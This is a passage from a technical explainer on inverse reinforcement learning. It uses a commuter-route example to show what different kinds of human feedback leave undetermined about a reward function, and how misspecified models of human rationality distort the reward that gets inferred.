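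Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with showing that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This holds only if the robot uses the same discount rate as the shaping. A robot with a discount rate of 0.5 would count the charge as 5 and gain 4 from any route past the bench, so it might detour to pass it.

### What each source leaves open

Two other changes to the reward can go undetected. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, moves reward among the several next states an action can lead to, while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

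Their results for the main sources, with $\beta$ known wherever there is noise, are as follows:

| Source | What unlimited data leave open | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faultless behaviour | Every reward under which the same actions are best | Yes |
| Noisily rational behaviour | Potential shaping; redistribution among next states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps that are never reachable | Yes |
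| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noise-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least what the noisy version leaves open, and the scale of the reward | Not always |
| Noise-free comparisons of fragments | At least the scale and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

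A very large group of reward functions fits faultless behaviour. One can assign any long-run value to each state, give each optimal action the reward needed to match that value, and give every other action any reward too low to match it. The result in the table assumes that the person takes every optimal action some of the time. Without that assumption, an action the person never takes could be equally good, and a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour.

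Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the gap for noisy behaviour by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of $nk$ numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to one, so behaviour provides only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. In a grid with 100 places and four actions, that means 300 known numbers for 400 unknown ones. The free numbers are the long-run values of the states. If someone chose a value $v(s)$ for every state, exactly one reward function would fit both those values and the observed policy $\pi$:

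$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Of the kinds of data in the table, comparisons between fragments identify the reward most precisely, but this result depends on which fragments the learner may compare. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. This is the same as asking whether the walker would rather take the step or skip it. If all fragments have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes both totals equally and leaves the answers the same. The learner then can't tell whether a minute of walking is worth −1 or +1. This matters in a task that ends on arrival, because a robot that gets +1 per minute will delay arriving for as long as it can.

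The result also assumes that people judge a fragment by adding up its rewards, known as its partial return. If they judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues argue, fragments no longer reveal potential shaping, because its changes to the values at the start and end of the fragment cancel its change to the summed reward. But shaping is usually harmless, and judgements by regret do reveal the constant, since rewarding a robot for each extra step changes which decisions are good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) similarly cites later work by Knox and colleagues for the claim that the regret model has more desirable identifiability properties than partial return.

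### Why noisy answers can reveal more than faultless ones

A faultless walker who compares A and B says B every time, which only shows that $w$ is at least 1. A walker with $\beta = 1$ says B 88% of the time, and the learner can work backwards from that frequency:

$$r(B) - r(A) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(B \succ A)}{1 - P(B \succ A)} = \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx 2.$$

The gap is $2(w-1) = 2$, so $w = 2$. Repeating one question often enough identifies the weight exactly. Errors are more common when two options are close, so the error rate measures how far apart they are, while answers without errors would reveal only which one is better.

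A learner that can offer enough different options can get around this. If it could offer paths of every length, it could find the exact point at which a faultless walker switches preference, which gives $w$. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, one step is worth 1 and another is worth $1 + \gamma$, so taking the first step twice is as good as taking the second once, and this tie fixes the ratio between the two rewards. An environment with few options may offer no such ties, which is why the table gives a range for noise-free fragments.

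The advantage of noise depends heavily on its assumed form. If $\beta$ is unknown, the learner can't distinguish a walker with large rewards and a low $\beta$ from one with small rewards and a high $\beta$, because both make the same choices with the same probabilities. Knowing that the walker values a minute at 1, as in this example, would settle the scale, but usually nobody knows such a number in advance. If the learner uses Christiano and colleagues' version of the formula, which assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, it will treat some of the wrong answers as random slips, although this walker never answers at random, and infer that $w$ is 2.24.

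The problem is worse if the error rate doesn't depend on the gap. A walker who presses the wrong key 12% of the time on every question picks B over A 88% of the time whether $w$ is 1.1 or 2.9, and the learner still computes $w = 2$. A second question can expose the mistake. This walker also picks B over C 88% of the time, and from that the same formula gives $w = 1$. The two estimates can't both be right, so the learner has reason to doubt the formula.

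Repeating a question doesn't necessarily produce independent answers, either, because someone who sees the same two routes a hundred times will probably remember what they said before. Skalse and colleagues' result for noisy comparisons is best understood as a limit on what such data could reveal, and real answers are likely to reveal much less.

### When outcomes are random

If the outcome of every action is certain, a ranking of whole trajectories is enough for the robot to choose well, because it can take the top one. The ranking may not be enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a new path goes through a gate. The walk has a total reward of −5 if the gate is open and −10 if it is locked and the walker has to go round. Route B has a total reward of −8. A walker who ranks without error puts the open gate first, route B second and the locked gate last.

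If the gate is open half the time, the new path is worth −7.5 on average and the robot should take it. But the walker would give the same ranking if the locked gate were worth −20. The new path would then average −12.5, and B would be better. Even unlimited error-free rankings of these three outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases.

Noisy answers with a known $\beta$ would decide it, because they reveal whether B is better than the locked gate by 2 or by 12. The learner could also ask whether the walker would rather have B for certain or toss a coin between the open gate and the locked one. Skalse and colleagues show that faultless answers to all such questions identify the reward up to a positive multiple, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and the rewards for unreachable steps. This is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's result on utility, applied to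 trajectories. It assumes that people judge a gamble by its average reward.

### Moving to another environment

The ambiguity in behaviour may be harmless where the learner collected its data and harmful elsewhere. Suppose the learner watches the walker choose between B and the gate path, treated as a single action with two outcomes. However long it watches, it can learn only the path's average reward, which is −7.5. Several rewards fit, and they make different predictions if the gate starts to open 90% of the time:

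| Reward if open | Reward if locked | Average, gate open 50% of the time | Average, gate open 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −5 (true) | −10 (true) | −7.5 | −5.5 |
| −10 | −5 | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| 126.9 | −141.9 | −7.5 | 100 |

A robot that has learned the second version will now avoid the gate and take B, with a regret of 2.5. The third version shows that the average in the new environment can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove in their transfer theorem that this holds generally. For any true reward function, any two environments, and any choice of numbers $L(s,a)$, some reward function fits the first environment as well as the true one does. In the second environment, that function gives an expected reward of exactly $L(s,a)$ to each action whose outcome probabilities differ between the two environments. The proof solves two equations for each such action, as one would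 to fill in the third row of the table.

The theorem applies to any data that depend on the reward only through the long-run values of actions, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour. It does not apply in the same way to comparisons of trajectories, because the learner can query the open gate and the locked gate separately. But if the gate was never locked in the first environment, a learner that compares only walks possible there cannot learn what a locked gate is worth.

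The theorem also requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on where the walker is and which way they turn, it cannot be redistributed between outcomes, and the theorem no longer applies. Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on these two things. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that dropping this assumption reveals important structure that the earlier analysis missed. Any task can be made to satisfy the assumption by adding states, such as "standing at a locked gate", but the learner's data would have to record those states too.

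Even with this assumption, a reward learned in one place can fail in another. In the example of the walk past the bench, suppose the walker reaches the bench by turning left at the door. The shaped reward gives 5 for turning left and −14 for walking on from the bench. Builders then reroute the left-hand path straight to the station and open a right-hand path worth −2. Turning left is really worth −4, but the robot still counts it as 5 and no longer incurs the penalty at the bench, so it turns left, with a regret of 2. The error persists because the reward is attached to turning left; a reward for arriving at the bench would have disappeared once the path no longer passed it.

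### Learning from several environments

Skalse and colleagues observe that within one environment most sources leave similar ambiguities about the reward, so they suggest collecting data from several environments. In the gate example, when the gate is open half the time, behaviour shows that $0.5a + 0.5b = -7.5$, where $a$ is the reward if the gate is open and $b$ is the reward if it is locked. When the gate is open 90% of the time, behaviour shows that $0.9a + 0.1b = -5.5$. Together the two equations give $a = -5$ and $b = -10$. An action with more possible outcomes would need more environments.

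Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments, or one environment with two discount rates, identify a reward function up to a constant if the reward does not depend on the next state. The result requires that people have the same reward in both cases and choose by the exponential formula with a known $\beta$.

The bus engines show how this works with discount rates. Let a new engine cost $c$ and save $u$ in every later month, and ignore later replacements. With $\beta = 1$, the logarithm of the odds that a manager replaces the engine is

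$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,u - c.$$

Suppose a manager with a monthly discount factor of 0.9 replaces the engine 67% of the time. The log-odds of replacement are then 0.7, so $9u - c = 0.7$, where $u$ is the saving and $c$ is the cost. A saving of 0.3 with a cost of 2 fits this equation, but so does a saving of 0.5 with a cost of 3.8. Suppose a second manager has the same saving and cost but a discount factor of 0.5, and replaces the engine 15% of the time. This gives $u - c = -1.7$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $8u = 2.4$, so $u$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 2.

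The two environments have to differ enough for this to work in practice. With the second manager's discount factor at 0.5, overestimating that manager's log-odds by 0.1 shifts the learner's estimate of the cost by about 0.1. If the discount factor were 0.91, the same error would shift the estimate by 0.8. Cao and colleagues warn that this sensitivity matters because of statistical errors, although their theorem only covers whether a unique solution exists.

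It is also hard to find two people who want exactly the same things and differ only in patience. Observing one person in two places seems more realistic. The learner can partly check the assumption of a shared reward, because data from people with different rewards will often produce equations with no solution. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives further conditions for identifying a reward from two or three experts, including the case where only the discount rate differs.

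A deadline can take the place of a second environment. On the last step, only the final state lies ahead, so if the learner knows what that state is worth, the person's choices reveal the relative immediate rewards of their actions. Choices on earlier steps then reveal how much the person values the places those actions lead to. Cao and colleagues show that this can identify a reward that stays the same over time if the person can reach every state in the same number of steps and their actions allow enough variety in where they spend their time. It fails, for example, for someone who must alternate between home and the office, because adding 9 to the reward at home and subtracting 10 at the office (with a discount rate of 0.9) changes none of their decisions.

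### When the learner can choose the environments

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh let the learner design the tasks. Suppose the learner knows that $w$ is between 0 and 10 and can build a path across one metre of lawn beside a detour. The learner first makes the lawn path 5 minutes shorter than the detour, and a faultless walker crosses the lawn, so $w$ is at most 5. When the lawn path is 2.5 minutes shorter, the walker crosses again, so $w$ is at most 2.5. When it is 1.25 minutes shorter, the walker takes the detour, so $w$ is between 1.25 and 2.5. Each new path halves the range, which is about 0.08 wide after seven paths.

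In this version, every state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, except for a reference state with a reward of 0. From any other state, the person can either stay for good or move to the reference state for good. In each task, the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying, and the person's choice shows whether the state's own reward is large enough to make staying worthwhile. Seven tasks are enough to determine every reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

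That figure understates how much data the method needs. Each demonstration here records what the person does from every starting state, so a grid with 100 places would need about 700 choices. The person must also make no mistakes. If the walker wrongly takes the first detour, the learner permanently rules out every value below 5, including the true one.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) also covers a learner that can't design its own tasks and must choose from a fixed set of environments. It shows that choosing the most informative environment at each step is within logarithmic factors of the best possible strategy.

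When the learner has no say in the tasks, identification is usually out of reach, but it may still be able to avoid mistakes. In Amin, Jiang and Singh's method for this case, the robot keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of reward weights, that contains every weight it still considers possible. It acts on the weights at the centre. If its behaviour falls short by more than $\epsilon$, the person shows it what to do, and the robot discards the half of the ellipsoid that the demonstration rules out and fits a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. With $d$ weights, the robot needs at most

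$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

corrections, whatever order the tasks come in. For ten weights and a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 1,570. No method can avoid a number that grows at least in proportion to $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ in the worst case. The robot may never identify the reward. If it faces the same task every day, it can copy the first correction and learn nothing more, but it also has no need to.

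More data from a fixed set of paths cannot identify the reward for anything all the paths share, such as ending at the station. Larian and colleagues found the same limit in simulated grids when they computed the feasible reward set from all the optimal demonstrations in each layout. How far the set shrank depended on how the layout let features vary between routes, not on the amount of feedback.

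### Choosing when several rewards remain

Most learners pick one reward from the feasible set and act as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the choice is arbitrary and comes with no estimate of how much could go wrong. They also find Skalse and colleagues' test too strict, because a data source fails it if even one pair of rewards leads to different results, however small the difference. Their proposal is to choose whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

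$$x^* = \arg\min_{x}\, \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \,\text{loss}(r, x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set and $x$ is the thing to choose, such as a policy. The worst-case loss of $x^*$ then measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose.

When the purpose is to find a good policy, the loss is regret. Suppose the walker's choices have narrowed $w$ to between 1 and 3, and the robot can also take the 4.5-minute shortcut:

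| Route | Regret if w = 1 | Regret if w = 3 | Worst reward | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 4 | −13 | 4 |
| Shortcut | 0 | 1.5 | −10.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | −9 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | −9 | 2.5 |

A robot that settles on $w = 1.2$ takes the shortcut and risks a regret of 1.5. The robust choice is B, because its regret is at most 0.5. Minimising the maximum regret also favours B over C, whose regret can reach 2.5. Inverse reward design instead plans for the worst-case reward, which leaves B and C tied.

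Lazzati and Metelli tested a version of this idea on one small simulated problem. A car drives along a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, and a simulated person, Alice, values passing them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner is given one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories, all consistent with Alice's reward. It must estimate how much more total reward Alice would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39.

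The Rob-ReL algorithm searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the smallest and largest answers, −0.62 and 1.02. It reports the midpoint, 0.2, and guarantees an error of no more than half the range, or 0.82. The actual error was 0.19. A learner that picked an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

The experiment does little more than illustrate the calculation, since the learner knew the policies and the environment exactly. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the six pieces of evidence don't establish which way of steering Alice prefers. Choosing the midpoint halves the worst possible error but adds no information. When the guarantee is too weak to be useful, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback where possible.

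If the goal is to output a reward function, the robust choice may be one that the data rule out. For example, if only $w = 1$ and $w = 3$ were still possible, reporting $w = 2$ would give an error of 1 in either case, while reporting 1 or 3 would risk an error of 2.

Imperfect examples can narrow the set further. Suppose a friend with the same preferences takes route A, and the learner knows the friend's choices are never more than 2 worse than the best. At $w = 3$, A would be 4 worse, which exceeds that limit. Only values up to 2 satisfy it, so the feasible set shrinks from between 1 and 3 to between 1 and 2. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies whether several such imperfect demonstrators can identify the set of true rewards without an optimal example.

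All these guarantees require the true reward to be in the feasible set. If the friend's choices can be up to 6 worse than the best and the true $w$ is 3, the learner has excluded the true reward, so the outcome can be worse than the worst case it computed.

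## Errors from a wrong model of the person

Even with unlimited data, a learner can identify a reward only if it has a correct model of how the person turns reward into behaviour. That model may be wrong about which routes the walker considered, what the walker judges when comparing clips, or whether the walker is trying to teach. If the model is right about all of this, the learner still needs a value for the rationality coefficient $\beta$, and many learners use 1.

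Suppose the learner considers $w = 0.5$ and $w = 2$ equally likely, and the walker, whose true $w$ is 2, slips once and picks A over B. The odds in favour of $w = 0.5$ are then

$$\frac{P(A \succ B \mid w = 0.5)}{P(A \succ B \mid w = 2)} = \frac{1 + e^{2\beta}}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds are about 6 to 1. With $\beta = 5$, they are about 22,000 to 1, so after a single answer the learner assigns almost all its probability to something false. Correct answers also count for more at $\beta = 5$, and two of them bring the odds back to about even.

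Collecting more answers doesn't remove the error from assuming the wrong $\beta$ if $w$ can take any value. The walker's true $\beta$ is 1, and they pick B over A 88% of the time. With $\beta = 5$, a person would pick the worse option 12% of the time only if the two were nearly equal. A learner that assumes $\beta = 5$ therefore infers $w = 1.2$, and its robot takes the shortcut across 2 metres of lawn. A learner that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ errs in the other direction and infers $w = 3$.

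### Measuring β

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to measure $\beta$ before learning a person's reward. In the calibration stage, the person receives a made-up reward function from the learner and gives feedback as if that reward were their own. Because the reward is known, $\beta$ is the only unknown, and the learner picks the value of $\beta$ that makes the feedback most probable.

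For example, the learner might tell the walker to pretend that crossing a metre of lawn is exactly as bad as 2 extra minutes, and then ask 20 questions in which one route is better by 2. If the walker picks the better route 17 times, the estimate is $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(17/3) \approx 0.87$. One more mistake would lower it to 0.69, and with no mistakes there would be no finite estimate.

In the simulations, the task was to cross a 10 × 10 grid whose tiles had four colours, each with its own reward. Simulated people gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then five on the unknown one. The learner fitted a separate $\beta$ for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. For a stop, the person saw the robot's planned route and chose when it should end. When the simulated people made many mistakes, a learner with a fitted $\beta$ had lower regret than one with $\beta$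 fixed at 1, and did about as well as one given the true value.

Assuming too high a $\beta$ did more damage than assuming too low a one. Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain this:

1. If the person makes a mistake, the probability of that choice under the true reward is less than $\exp(-\beta \times \text{loss})$, where the loss is how much worse the choice was than the best option. For the walker's slip the loss is 2, so the limit is 14% at $\beta = 1$ and 0.005% at $\beta = 5$.
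2. The learner becomes more confident as the assumed $\beta$ rises. At 0 the evidence changes nothing, and towards infinity the learner rules out every reward under which the choice was not the best.
3. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the most likely ones for any finite $\beta$.

The claim about faultless people seems wrong. When the walker correctly says B over A and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$, $w = 4$ is more likely than the true value of 2, as in the first example of a comparison. The proof shows that the person's choice has the highest reward of all the options, but the proposition also needs no other reward function to give this choice a higher probability. A weaker claim holds and is enough to explain the asymmetry. Under the true reward, a correct choice is at least as probable as it would be if the person picked at random. One correct answer therefore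 can't lead a learner with a low $\beta$ to nearly rule out the true reward, whereas one wrong answer can lead a learner with a high $\beta$ to do so.

Underestimating $\beta$ hardly affected regret in the simulations, but it moved the inferred weights further from the true ones, which could matter in a different environment.

### When the errors are not random

A fitted $\beta$ can also help when people have systematic biases that the learner does not model. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who undervalued later rewards (myopia), people who judged a route by its most intense moments, and people who overestimated or underestimated the chance of good outcomes. Fitting $\beta$ lowered regret for the first two biases but not for the third. For demonstrators who were both myopic and swayed by intense moments, regret fell from 0.37 with the default $\beta$ to 0.11 with the fitted one, on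 a scale where random behaviour scores 1. A learner given the exact biases had a regret of 0.05.

The fitted $\beta$ makes the learner trust the behaviour less but doesn't correct the person's bias. This is useful if the person is about as unreliable on the next reward as on the calibration rewards. The best $\beta$ for a myopic person was nearly the same whatever the reward, but for an optimist it varied widely, so a value measured on one reward was a poor guide to the value for another. A stable $\beta$ wasn't always enough to identify the reward, however. At the most extreme myopia, the formula with a fitted $\beta$ described the behaviour well, but about equally well under every candidate reward, so the learner still couldn't identify the right one.

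The same team ran a study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards, which stayed on the screen throughout. The team deliberately made demonstrations awkward by having the marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction if the person didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen counted the steps on each colour. The team fitted $\beta$ on four of a person's rewards and tested the learner on the fifth, which made 35 trials across the seven people.

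Fitting the model of the person improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The largest gain came when the learner chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These p-values are probably too small, because the test seems to treat the 35 trials as independent although they came from seven people. The study also can't show that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons, because the experimenters built the interfaces to make demonstrations noisier.

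In this design, calibration takes 20 extra answers for each kind of feedback, four times as many as the learner then used to infer the reward. It also requires people to act on somebody else's reward as reliably as they act on their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get people to adopt a given reward function, and suggest that a learner could instead estimate $\beta$ and the unknown reward together.

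In the walker's case this needs only a second question. The walker says B over A 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 2 and 1:

$$2\beta(w - 1) = 2, \qquad \beta(3 - w) = 1.$$

The only solution is $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. No made-up reward is necessary, but the walker has to answer both questions many times and be equally reliable on each.

### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

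Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations, which are choices from many options, carry more information than comparisons only when people are fairly reliable. When people were very error-prone, comparisons were more informative, even with the same $\beta$ for both.

The walker's three routes show the same effect. Suppose the learner starts with equal belief in $w = 0.5$, 2 and 4. Information here means the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty, in bits, and the learner needs 1.58 bits to settle on one value:

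| β | Walker chooses from A, B and C | Walker compares A with C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.84 |

Route B is a middling option whatever the value of $w$. An error-prone walker often takes it, and the learner gains little from seeing that. Comparing A with C excludes B and uses the two routes that differ most in their use of the lawn. Ghosal and colleagues explain their result the same way, and add that comparisons lose this advantage when the reward has many unknown weights. A single comparison can then easily involve a difference the person is indifferent to.

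A learner that selects its own queries therefore needs a value for $\beta$ before it starts. In one simulation, people had a $\beta$ of 10 for comparisons, 1 for stops and 0.1 for demonstrations. Using the correct values to select queries helped more than using them to interpret the answers, because the learner then mostly selected comparisons. When the default $\beta$ was too high for every kind of feedback, using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more than it had before.

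### Whether a small error in the model stays small

No model of a person will be perfect, and even a nearly correct one can lead to a badly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any data set of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but the learner's squared error in the reward weights is still more than half the largest possible.

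The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the actions in the data. In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and a weight $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers earn more reward. People with a $\theta$ close to 0 mostly choose low numbers, but they are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number in one tiny interval. If the interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour barely differs from what the model predicts. If the interval lies around 0.9 and the data contain only 0.9, the learner infers a high $\theta$ even though the person's $\theta$ is almost 0.

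Nobody is likely to have a quirk at precisely the angles that a log happens to contain. Hong and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward weights change, with a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected error then has a limit:

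$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

Here $\theta^*$ denotes the true reward weights and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving $D$ halves the limit.

Suppose a walker with $w = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$ chooses among A, B and C, and the learner assumes $\beta = 1$. Then $D$ is 0.067. If $w$ must lie between 0.5 and 4, $c$ is about 0.2, so the estimate of $w$ can be off by at most 0.8. With unlimited data, the learner infers $w = 1.8$, so the actual error is 0.2. This limit is useless when $c$ is close to 0, which happens when the walker's choices hardly change with $w$.

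Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for people with false beliefs about the environment and for people who are too short-sighted. These bounds show that $D$ shrinks along with the bias, but they are very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount rate of 0.9, the bound on $D$ is 16 for someone who mistakes a 50% chance for 51%.

In their simulations, by contrast, a small divergence came with a small reward error in every case. Some demonstrators crossed a grid with lava and underestimated how often they would slip. Others steered a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander with a wrong idea of its physics, or before they had finished learning to fly it.

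In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them. The players often crashed before moving far enough sideways, because they misjudged gravity. The learner had to infer where the landing pad was, starting from a model of a near-perfect pilot. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation program into that model, the error in the pad's inferred position fell steadily.

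This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the imitation program also served as the true person, so the improved models were partial copies of the correct answer. A psychologist's improved model might become more accurate without getting better at inferring rewards. For example, Milli and Dragan's model of teachers predicted behaviour much better but didn't improve reward inference.

### Which departures do no harm

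Skalse and Abate set out to describe every tolerable departure from the behaviour a learner assumes. They measure the error in a reward by its STARC distance from the true one. The distance is 0 if both rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if the rewards are opposites. For a learner that assumes noisily rational behaviour, a departure is tolerable exactly when the person's behaviour matches what the learner's model predicts for a reward close to the true one.

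A walker with $w = 2$ who treats every metre of lawn as 1.1 metres behaves like an accurate walker with $w = 2.2$, so the learner infers 2.2, which is a small error. But the commuter who keeps putting off renewing a travel pass behaves like a consistent planner who hardly wants the pass. The learner then infers a reward far from the true one, which is too large an error to tolerate.

With unlimited data, a wrong $\beta$ is harmless by this standard because it affects only the scale of the inferred reward. If the walker's $\beta$ is 0.5, a learner that assumes 1 and can adjust the values of both a minute and a metre infers a reward of $-0.5$ per minute and $-1$ per metre, which ranks every route correctly. The learner that inferred $w = 1.8$ went wrong because it had fixed the value of a minute at 1. Ghosal and colleagues fixed the overall size of the reward weights, which has a similar effect,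 and their learners had very little data.

Learners that assume the person behaves optimally do worse. If the error allowed in the inferred reward is set below a certain level, any departure from that assumption can push the error over the limit, because even data that fit the assumption are consistent with rewards that differ by more than the limit.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner can tolerate every departure from its model that changes behaviour only slightly only when very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward meets this condition. The problem arises with people whose preferences are very weak. Suppose a walker's reward is one thousandth of the usual one, with $w = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. This walker takes routes A, B and C 33.30%, 33.37% and 33.33% of the time. A walker with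 the opposite reward takes them 33.37%, 33.30% and 33.33% of the time. A change of less than a tenth of a percentage point therefore reverses the learner's conclusion. Skalse and Abate point out that such weak preferences are unlikely, and that one could exclude them by setting a minimum size for the reward.

Errors about the environment are harder to exclude. The path through the gate is worth −7.5 on average because the gate is open half the time. A learner whose model has the gate open 51% of the time accepts any pair of rewards that averages −7.5 at that rate. One such pair is −5 for an open gate and −10.1 for a locked one, which is nearly right, but another is 240 and −265.1. At the real rate of 50%, the second pair averages −12.55, so a robot that later learns the correct rate will avoid the gate and take B.

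Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the learner's beliefs about the environment can lead to a STARC distance of 0.5 or more, which is close to having learned nothing about the true reward. The same holds for errors in the discount rate. For example, shaping with a potential of 1,000 at the bench cancels out at a discount rate of 0.9 but leaves a difference of 10 at 0.91.

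This result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' error limit, which shrinks as the person's beliefs become more accurate, because the two rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate let every combination of state, action and next state have its own reward, so the reward can always change in some directions without affecting behaviour. Along those directions the likelihood is flat, $c$ is 0, and Hong and colleagues' limit doesn't apply. Their limit applies when the reward has few unknown weights and the data determine all of them, as with the walker's $w$, but this requires knowing in advance which few features the person cares about.

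### People who are still learning

Most learners assume that a person behaves the same way throughout, but someone who has just moved house tries out the options first. Suppose a walker with $w = 4$ tries A, B and C on the first three mornings and then settles on C. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ and starts with equal belief in $w = 0.5$, 2 and 4 treats the three trials as evidence of the walker's preferences, and its belief in the true value falls to 0.7%. The walker has to take C on five more mornings before the learner rates $w = 4$ as the most probable value.

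If the algorithm accounts for the fact that the person is still learning, the person's early behaviour becomes useful. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes two buttons that each give an apple or a banana. In the extreme case, both buttons give each fruit half the time. An expert then has no reason to prefer either button, so the expert's choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who presses one button, gets a banana and switches to the other has probably shown a preference for apples.

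They then compared simulated experts with simulated beginners, who improved by trial and error, on a small, slippery grid with 25 possible rewards. The beginners could reveal more about their reward than the experts when choices were noisy ($\beta = 2$), but the experts revealed more when choices were more reliable ($\beta = 10$). Both results depend on the learner using the right model of the person. When it modeled beginners as experts or experts as beginners, the probability it gave the true reward after 181 attempts was barely above the initial 4%.

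Modelling the beginner as someone who improves mattered more than getting the details of that improvement right. In most cases the algorithm still did well when it modelled the person as learning but used the wrong settings for the learning process. All the beginners were simulated, though, and the wrong settings belonged to the same family of learning rules as the right ones. Real people may not fit that family, because they also read instructions, generalise from other tasks and get bored.

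Giles and Chan mention the simpler remedy of letting people practise before recording anything. This takes up their time and discards their early behaviour. Modelling the learning process takes no extra time from them, but the algorithm needs the attempts in their original order, an assumption about how people improve, and a record of what happened after each attempt. A commuter's phone may provide that record, but it probably doesn't show how much the commuter already knew about the routes when the log began.

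### Declaring how bad a demonstrator may be

Another way to avoid a wrong $\beta$ is to drop the choice formula that uses it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* instead uses a declared bound $\epsilon$ for each demonstrator, meaning that the person's behaviour is at most $\epsilon$ worse than the best. The learner keeps every reward consistent with all the bounds.

The walker's friend takes route A and has a bound of 2, so $w$ is at most 2. Suppose a second friend with the same preferences takes route C and has a bound of 1, so $w$ is at least 2. The learner can then infer that $w$ is exactly 2, although neither friend took the best route. A learner that instead pools the two walks and applies the choice formula with $\beta = 1$ infers that $w$ is about 1.3.

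Under the general theorem behind this, the learner needs enough variety among demonstrators that every seriously wrong reward would push at least one of them over the bound. The demonstrators don't have to be good. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible reward set, and it shrinks the set whenever some remaining reward would make that person worse than declared.

In tests on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. Under the inferred reward, truly optimal behaviour fell short of the optimum by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55. In a second experiment, a small language model was trained on arithmetic problems that required up to five calculator tools, using five simulated demonstrators who each understood one tool. The learned scores ranked a perfect answer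 above a nearly perfect one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for maximum entropy IRL.

These tests suit the new method because each demonstrator made the same mistakes every time, while the choice formula assumes mistakes are random. In the grid tests, the competing learner also used $\beta = 1$ for everyone instead of a fitted value. The researchers further helped the new method by assuming that a certain policy was much worse than the demonstrators. Among the remaining rewards, the method favoured those that put the largest gap between the two.

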